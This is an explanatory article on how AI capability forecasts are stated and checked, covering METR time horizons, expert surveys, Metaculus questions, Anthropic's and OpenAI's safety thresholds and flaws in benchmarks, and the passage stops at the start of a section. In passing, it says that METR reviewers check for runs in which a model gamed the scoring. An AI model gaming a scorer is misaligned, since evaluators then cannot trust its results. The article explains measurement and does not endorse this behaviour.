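# Forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability, and checking the forecasts

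## What a dated forecast of an AI ability says

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will be able to do a given thing. A forecast may be as narrow as whether AI will reach a certain score on a mathematics test by December, or as broad as when it will outdo skilled professionals at every kind of desk work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked at forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that experts' dates had moved over five years from around mid-century towards the near term. They also found that the field lacks forecasts whose dates have already passed, which would show how far to trust the rest.

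A forecast's *threshold* is the level of ability it specifies. One such threshold is an AI system completing, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave even odds that an AI would reach this threshold by 2030. The median superforecaster (a person with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) gave even odds of this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

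"Median" has two meanings in those sentences. A forecaster's median is the date by which she puts the chance at 50%, and a group's median is the middle value when its members' answers are listed in order. The experts' 2030 is therefore the middle one of their individual 50% dates, and many of them gave later dates.

A forecast's *range* is the time between when it is made and its due date. Here, short-range means up to about two years, and long-range means ten years or more. The same threshold can have both short-range and long-range forecasts. In spring 2026, the superforecasters' date was close to two years away, the experts' was between two and ten years away, and the public's was at least ten years away.

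### The parts of a forecast

To be checkable, a forecast must specify a system, a set of tasks, a score, the test conditions, a date, a probability and the source that will be used to judge the outcome. If any of these is missing, two careful readers may interpret the forecast differently.

Any AI model could satisfy the institute's question. Metaculus (2025), a website that collects forecasts from its users, posted a question with the same eight hours and 80%, but only a Google model of the scale of Gemini 2.5 Pro could satisfy it. That threshold is harder to meet, since a much larger model that passes does not count.

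The tasks belong to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. They form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the set has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. For most of the tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the work, and timed them. "Eight hours" therefore describes how long a task takes a human professional, not how long an AI can run unattended. An AI that succeeds at such a task is typically several times faster.

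METR likens its human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who comes to the project cold, so eight hours on its scale doesn't mean eight hours of an ordinary job. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. The choice of tasks can change the number greatly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that Google and OpenAI published about their staff's use of AI to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and the second figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his reckoning, estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long. The two kinds of task differ in more than messiness, because an insider who knows the code would also finish many of METR's tasks sooner than METR's paid testers did. But a forecast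 of "eight-hour software tasks" that doesn't name a task set could be right on one of these scales and wrong by a factor of dozens on the other.

The score is an 80% success rate. METR calls the whole measure the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. It publishes horizons at 50% and 80%, and forecasters have to specify which one they mean, since the 80% horizon is shorter. The percentage is an average over tasks that vary in difficulty for the model. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. When METR ran it on tasks of about that length, it always solved roughly a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

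Test conditions include the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and memory management that testers set up for a model. METR tests harnesses on a small group of tasks, then runs the model six separate times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. A different harness or a higher limit could produce a different horizon for the same model.

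The deadline in a forecast can be ambiguous. "By 2030" might mean by the first day of that year or by the last, whereas the institute's wording, "2030 or earlier", includes the whole year. The date of a milestone also depends on which event is counted. The institute records that a model passed three hours at 80% on 8 May 2026, when METR posted the result, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the same milestone in April. A month's difference hardly matters to a forecast for 2030, but it could decide whether a forecast for the end of April was correct.

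The probability lets a later reader grade the forecast, and the deciding source, here METR's published measurements, settles what happened. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules that specify the deciding source, the date and the test. They need care because a source can change after the forecast is made. In May 2026 METR attached a notice that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented newer results from METR, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Someone who forecast in April what "METR's benchmark" would show now needs a rule for which version counts.

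### Three forms of the same belief

Forecasters state their views in three closely related ways: as the probability of an event by a date, as a spread of probability over many dates, or as the score they expect on a fixed date. Suppose that in spring 2026 a forecaster held the following view of the eight-hour threshold.

| Period | Chance that an AI first passes in this period | Chance that one has passed by its end |
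|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 25% | 30% |
| 2028 | 20% | 50% |
| 2029 | 15% | 65% |
| 2030 | 10% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | |

The first form, "a 30% chance by the end of 2027", uses one cell of the table. The second form is the whole middle column. Adding down the middle column gives the running totals in the right-hand column, and subtracting neighbouring totals gives the middle column back. Her median is the end of 2028, when the running total reaches 50%, but her most likely year is 2027.

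To reach the third form, write *M*(*t*) for the longest 80% horizon that METR has published by date *t*, and *T* for the date on which that record first reaches eight hours. A record cannot fall, so *T* comes on or before *t* exactly when *M*(*t*) is at least eight hours, and the two probabilities are equal:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*M*(*t*) ≥ 8 hours)

At the end of 2028 both sides are 50%, and so her median forecast of the best horizon on that date is eight hours. For the end of 2027 she gives only a 30% chance of eight hours or more. Her median score for that date must be lower, though the 30% by itself does not say how much lower. (The equation also assumes that the testers let old results stand. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026 that had affected its measurements.)

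Published forecasts usually give probabilities for only a few dates. The Metaculus question on Google's models showed a 25% chance by 4 December 2028, 50% by 18 July 2029 and 75% by 4 March 2030. If the probability rises evenly between the last two dates, the chance by the end of 2029 is about 68%. These numbers came from a single forecaster, so they are useful for little beyond practising the arithmetic.

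A spread over dates also has to leave room for "never", and headlines tend to drop that part. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in two steps. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, on a demanding definition: AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *If* that happened, the expert dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. Even odds overall therefore arrive somewhere near 2058, eight years after the date that a reader would probably carry away. (The product of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one expert believes.)

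Converting an expected score into a date requires an assumption about growth. The institute also asked for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. To grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030, the horizon would have to double only once every 39 months. These medians could mean that the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or that they answered the two questions separately without comparing their answers.

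### Who makes them

Entrants in forecasting contests and open surveys commonly predict scores on a fixed date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares such predictions for five benchmarks of AI research skill with the results. In expert panels, selected scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry answer the same questions. The eight-hour forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel also includes superforecasters, whom the company Good Judgment picks for their accuracy in geopolitical tournaments (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Online platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part, and prediction markets pool them through bets.

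Trend analysts, including those at METR and the research group Epoch AI, measure past progress and project it forward. Scenario writers tell a dated story of how events might run. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project. Todd points out that it followed the course its writers thought most likely, and that their median forecast was later. In the table above, those two dates are also a year apart, so a scenario that fails to happen on time is weaker evidence against its writers' beliefs than it seems. AI companies announce what they expect to build and when. They see unreleased systems that outsiders do not, and they have a financial interest in what they predict. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

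### What the dates are for

Some preparations take too long to start only once an AI system has arrived, so companies have tied safeguards to thresholds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes one threshold that AI developers have chosen to watch and prepare for: AI that can automate AI research, which might speed up all other progress and so affect national security. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to do something similar by deciding in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Two of their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that does more than half of AI research.

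A planner who needs two years to build a safeguard cannot wait until AI reaches the threshold to start, and the median date is a poor deadline for finishing. On the figures in the table, a safeguard finished at the end of 2028 has a 50% chance of being too late. Finishing by the end of 2027 cuts that risk to 30%, and finishing by the end of 2026 cuts it to 5%. The planner needs these earlier probabilities, which a forecast that gives only "2028" leaves out.

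Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this sort, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. Before the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether the model would cause such an acceleration, or whether AI had already caused one during the model's development. METR did not set out to rule on compliance with the policy. By November it had completed a deeper investigation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, based on the investigation and the policy, she thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". That is one researcher's view, and Anthropic had some of the key findings redacted. If she is right, any safeguard the company meant to have ready by that threshold is already due.

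Sarma and colleagues think planners expect too much from dated forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether her own decision would change that chance. They think governments should use forecasts as defence planners use scenarios, preparing for several plausible, serious futures without waiting for experts to agree on the odds.

### Easy to check, easy to get right

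A forecast is easy to check if, once its date arrives, anyone can look up the answer and nobody has grounds to dispute it. It is easy to get right if a reasonably careful forecaster will rarely be wrong. People confuse these two properties, perhaps because weather forecasts for tomorrow have both.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 was easy to check because it was a single number from a named source on a fixed date, but it was hard to get right. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR posted an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Measured in doublings, the horizon had already grown by nearly nine-tenths of what the median expert had expected by the end of December.

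The same survey asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, "the technology of the century", which includes electricity, and 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture. No test or published measurement separates those levels, so a forecaster who favors level 8 could be right and still be arguing in 2040 with people who think the answer is 7 or 9.

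## Stating a threshold so that it can be checked

"Human-level AI" is as hard to judge as the upper levels of Silver's scale. To forecast a date for it, someone has to decide which tasks count, whether to compare the AI with a typical adult or a leading specialist, and whether the AI must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it. They also have to decide what would count as proof and who settles disputes about it. Each decision makes the phrase less vague, but most of them also replace part of the original idea with something easier to observe.

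A little notation shows where the loss occurs. Let *A* be the event that people care about, say the arrival of AI as capable as an educated adult, and let *C* be the event that the resolution criteria describe. For any date,

P(*A*) = P(*C*) + P(*A* without *C*) − P(*C* without *A*)

A forecaster who answers the question gives P(*C*), and a reader who wants P(*A*) has to guess the other two terms. A system might have the ability but fail some technical condition, or it might meet every condition and still lack the ability. Tighter criteria make it easier to establish whether *C* has happened, but they can make both mismatches more likely. Loose criteria keep *C* close to *A*, but then nobody can tell whether *C* has happened.

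### Four tests for a "weakly general" AI

Metaculus opened a question of the tight kind in January 2020. In an early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the target is still "artificial general intelligence"; the site later renamed it "weakly general AI". The question's author conceded that AGI is hard to define precisely. He chose a definition that stayed close to established benchmarks, and accepted that this arguably set a lower bar than a direct contest between human and machine. A single software system has to do four things, all of which he thought a typical college-educated person could do easily:

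- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges hold a typed conversation and try to tell whether their partner is a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader must work out from general knowledge what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
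- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a collection of specialised programs under one name. For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress while it plays.

The video game test and the requirement for a unified system are together probably delaying resolution. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market based on the Metaculus question, an anonymous bettor gave those two requirements as the reason for betting "no". One bettor is weak evidence, but the criteria themselves support this explanation. Anybody can type exam problems into a general-purpose model, but the fourth test requires somebody to let that same model learn a game from 1984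 by playing it, and to count the hours. Doing so wins an AI company no customers, so hardly anyone has a reason to run the trial. The clause about SAT papers might also delay resolution, because a model trained on much of the web has very likely read more than ten of them, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

Either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers would resolve the question. In a dispute, the author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date would be the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judges accepted it only much later, so people may still be forecasting a date that has already passed.

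The median forecast has moved later. It stood at 18 October 2025 when the prediction market opened. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed 19 April 2027. Metaculus gave 17 October 2027 two months later, 11 April 2028 by early April 2026, and 23 August 2028 on 26 July 2026. So in eleven months the forecast date moved sixteen months later, even though AI systems were improving. METR's record 80% time horizon roughly doubled in the spring of 2026 alone.

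This looks like growing pessimism, but the calendar is enough to explain it. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026. That day came and the question was still open. Strike out the 36%, scale the remaining 64% up to a whole, and the median lands in July 2029. The forecasters' actual median was almost eleven months earlier than that, so they had, if anything, grown more optimistic about the time still ahead. (The even spread overstates the effect somewhat. If the probability thins out towards 2030, as it probably does, the recalculated median falls nearer the start of 2029. The crowd also gained members along the way.)

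The prediction market used a looser rule. Its creator would resolve it "yes" if industry experts agreed, looking back, that weak AGI had arrived by the end of 2025. Another visitor wanted to bet but declined because of that rule, saying that industry experts are biased. The two versions show the trade-off. Resolving the exact one may depend on somebody playing an old video game, while the looser one relies on experts whom at least one potential bettor didn't trust.

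### Two wordings, decades apart

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking when they expected AI to reach two thresholds. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could fully take over every occupation. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, describes them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

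*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gives a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation will be automatable by 2116, 69 years later. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation. In the next edition of the survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the two dates were 2042 and 2098. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team behind the survey does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and framing may explain part of it.

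| Survey fielded | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the 2016 edition, the date for every task was 2061. Eight years of progress, including the arrival of ChatGPT, moved the answer by 19 years, while changing the wording moves it by 56 or more. This suggests that most respondents don't have a settled date in mind and that their answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

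Only answers to the same wording are therefore worth comparing over time. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all its questions matched those of 2016 and 2022. Other researchers reworded the definition of machine intelligence in a 2019 follow-up, which makes much of their data hard to compare with the rest, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Even when the wording stays the same, the pool of respondents can change. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, while the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish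 less.

Neither definition includes a test for whether the threshold has been reached. There is no list of every task, and both thresholds concern what machines could do, which may far exceed what people actually use them to do. The 2042 date is a fair summary of opinion in December 2024, but the survey has no resolution criteria, and someone would have to write them before anyone could judge the date right or wrong in 2042.

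AI Impacts also asked about narrower milestones, such as an AI building a payment-processing website from scratch, or writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new release. The pooled answers in 2023 gave each of these at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028. These milestones are much easier to check, although someone would still have to choose the listeners for the song test.

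The median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, the month in which AI Impacts published its latest survey, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. If mathematicians accept the proof, the median will have been some 28 years too late, but the milestone can't be counted as met until people competent to judge the proof have checked it. Mathematics at least has an established way to settle such claims, while a milestone that refers to "every task" does not. A question that asks whether AI has *solved* a problem should also state how much human help is allowed. Rodriguez, for example, writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI "helped settle" a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years.

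### Levels that a company declares

A company's own announcement gives a question writer a dated public event, which the surveys lack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, sorts risks into categories such as cybersecurity and defines levels within them, including "High" and "Critical". Many people would like to know when a model will reach "Critical", but OpenAI itself decides when one has.

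It does not always wait for proof. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a level "as a precaution", meaning that it could not rule the ability out. As a safety practice this is sensible. For a forecaster it splits the question in two. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that a model will have some dangerous ability by the end of next year. If it does, she expects the company to declare the level with 80% probability; if it does not, she allows a 20% chance of a precautionary declaration. Her forecast of a declaration should then be

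0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32 + 0.12 = 44%

Her probability of a declaration, 44%, happens to be close to her probability of the ability, 40%, but either can occur without the other. On her numbers, the ability is missing in more than a quarter of the worlds with a declaration (12 points out of 44). In a further 8% of worlds, the ability exists but the company keeps quiet or doesn't know. A forecaster can therefore lose points by misjudging the company's caution even after judging the technology correctly.

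A company can also remove the category that a forecast depends on. OpenAI's original framework covered persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs, but the company removed it in 2025. A question asked in 2024 about whether an OpenAI model would reach "High" for persuasion by the end of 2026 was then left without an answer. Resolving it as "no" would reward forecasters who doubted the models, when the cause was a policy decision. Annulling it would be fairer, but then a whole class of forecasts would drop out of the record whenever a company reorganises its documents. A fallback in the resolution criteria, such as a named experiment on persuasion by an outside body, would have allowed the question to be resolved.

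### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic worded its threshold for automated research much more carefully, but people still argued over it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, commits the company to treating the threshold as met "if we determine" either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

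The acceleration clause has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Second, it must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.

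A footnote explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the total would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic also warns against confusing this with a doubling of researchers' productivity, which may not double the rate of progress.

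According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold, though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company already saw signs of acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the September safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which is large but less than two times. The verdict then changed several times within nine days in November.

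On 2 November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Its central estimate was a rate about twice the earlier one. METR also reviewed the August denial in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and judged it "plausible" that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 6 November Cotra published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the source of her verdict that the threshold had been crossed. She took no part in the investigation and had read only the redacted report.

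In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes Anthropic's next two documents. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment to the prospectus, filed the next day, it wrote that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements appear to contradict each other, but Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

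The policy allows this. "Observe or expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before any existing model shows the effect, and "plausible" is a low standard of proof for the cause. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, not overall capabilities, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That range is wide enough that a careful reader could place the crossing in July, in October or in the future.

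Suppose someone forecast that Anthropic would reach the threshold by the end of October 2026. If "reach" means that the company determines it has met the threshold, the forecast was wrong by at most ten days, depending on when Anthropic made that determination. If it means that the pace of research had in fact doubled, the forecast may have come true months before the deadline. Cotra was writing about the pace. A forecaster who relied on the words "if we determine" would have had to wait for the filing, no matter how fast research was moving.

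Outsiders cannot easily settle the factual version, because the redactions cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a road map" for going faster. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions still leave the public having to trust METR's judgement, which METR itself regretted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thought the published report "is missing too much", and notes that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

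Under the policy, a declaration also requires Anthropic to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and submit its risk reports to outside review. Such duties could tempt a company to declare late. But a company selling shares has reason to warn investors early, in its prospectus. Someone who forecasts the declaration is therefore partly forecasting how the company will weigh these incentives.

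### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He gave a number and a deadline, which is more than most public forecasts offer, but he did not specify which body of code the 90% referred to.

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, nobody can check his forecast, because nobody counts that code. The count for his own company, Anthropic, comes from Anthropic itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figures, in which AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) records that by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude had written more than 90% of the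 code merged into its codebase. The latest date that Amodei's words allow is September 2025, so on the narrowest reading, which is also the most favourable to him, the forecast came true at least eight months late. On wider readings it may still be false, and there is no agreed source for checking them.

Counting also involves choices, such as how to attribute a line that Claude drafted and an engineer reworked. Counting only merged code leaves out whatever reviewers rejected. The AI share can also rise without people writing any less. If engineers and AI each write 10,000 lines a month, the AI share is 50%. If the engineers' output stays the same and AI's grows to 90,000 lines, the share rises to 90%, whether or not the extra 80,000 lines are useful.

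People cared about Amodei's forecast mainly because the share of code written by AI seemed to indicate the share of programmers' work it was doing. At Anthropic the two shares differ, so a forecaster could have been right about the 90% and badly wrong about how much still depended on people. In August 2026, when AI was already writing most of the company's code, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it completed the work with only high-level human supervision. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond.

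Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, object that companies report such things voluntarily, only occasionally, and each on its own measures. OpenAI, for instance, reports how many workdays of AI effort its research organisation uses for each human workday (5.7 in November 2026), which nobody can compare with a share of merged code. Pistillo's group wants companies to rate every category of research task on one six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which would give forecasters a common unit. They ask for separate ratings for each category because a company-wide average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

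### A checklist for question writers

Before publishing a question about AI, its writer can usefully do the following.

- Say what counts, and out of what total: whose code, which company's models, which occupations.
- Decide whether the question is about an ability or about somebody's announcement of it, and put that in the title.
- State whether an expectation is enough or only an observed result, and how much human help is allowed.
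- Ask of every test in the criteria who is going to run it, and why they would bother. If nobody will, drop the test or pay for it.
- Prefer a judge with nothing to gain from the answer. Where only the company can know, look up what a declaration would cost it.
- Write down what happens if the source revises its tasks, rewords its definition or abolishes the category.
- Give the draft to two people who disagree about AI, and have them resolve it for half a dozen invented outcomes. Rewrite it wherever they differ.
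- If the exact version has drifted too far from the original worry, ask a vaguer one alongside it and name the panel that will decide, much as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AGI.

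## Whether a test score measures the ability

A forecaster whose question passes every item on that checklist will get a clear answer on the due date. She may still learn little about the ability she had in mind, because a test score depends on a good deal besides the model that took the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes this dependence as an equation. In slightly simplified notation it is

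*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

Here *Y* is the published score, *θ* is the model's ability on the date of the test, *p* is the harness, *r* is the computing budget for the run, *j* is the scorer, and *ε* is chance. The function *h* turns ability into a score, and each benchmark version has its own *h*.

Costa calls this an accounting identity. He does not estimate its terms from data, and he allows that *θ* may stand for several abilities at once. The equation is useful as a list of what testers have to hold fixed. If a score rises between March and September while the version, harness, budget and scorer stay the same, the likely cause is a better model. If the harness and the version changed as well, the rise has three possible causes, which can't be separated using the two scores alone.

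### One model, several scores

The harness alone can change a score greatly. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text the model has in view while it works).

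The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, because it can run any company's model on the Standard harness. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Its figure of 99.9% may be closer to what a customer can get done, since she can use the context features too. But if every company uses its own tools, the scores compare engineering teams as well as models. A trend line that ran through older Standard scores and ended at 99.9% would also include a 37-point jump that didn't come from a better model. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" came true that day by OpenAI's figure but not by the foundation's.

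A model with a larger computing budget has more chances to notice and fix its mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after ten hours, the model would have failed at least half the time, unless knowing about the deadline made it work faster. AISI regards its results as a minimum, because novel behaviour in the models led it to believe that they can do more than it has shown. It also tested the model without the public version's guardrails, so most users could not reproduce the score.

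Changing the scorer can change a result even when the answers stay the same. Costa cites a study in which the marks for a fixed set of answers changed when researchers swapped the language model that graded them. Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to any colleague. AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic checks.

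### Faulty problems and exhausted tests

The function *h* also reflects mistakes in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a program tests each proposed solution. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed to solve. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could have scored as low as 84%.

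The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so the date of a test matters even if the benchmark stays the same. Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. When a test rejects a correct solution, it is often because the solution differs from the original programmer's. A model that remembers the original would pass such a test, while a better programmer who solved the problem differently would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore partly reflect better memory. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

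Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. In June 2026 it published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best score on the original Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

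Most of this rise of more than 90 points is real progress rather than an effect of the corrections. Suppose that 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors, and that the best model of 2025 had answered all of them correctly but been marked wrong. Even on this very generous assumption, its true score would have been 47%, still 50 points below Astra's. Only a rerun of the 2025 models on the corrected set would show exactly how much of the rise is real.

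Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best scores are so close to the maximum that testers can no longer use it to tell systems apart. A model far better than Astra could have scored only 2.4 points higher. Very hard benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where all models score close to zero however much they differ. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, less than six months before Astra's results, the best score on it was about 0.5%.

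The period between a test being too hard for any model and too easy to tell models apart can be short. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed. Because the success rate went from zero to nearly 100% from one model to the next, forecasters had no trend to extend.

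### How METR computes a time horizon

METR responded to saturation by grading tasks by how long they take people. Any task can be measured this way, so tasks from different tests can share one scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The original study, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), combined two existing benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new short tasks, some of which take a person about a second. The resulting scale covers a wider range than any ordinary benchmark. GPT-2 (2019) completed tasks that take people two seconds half the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) had the same success rate on tasks that take people about 50 minutes.

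The calculation has four steps.

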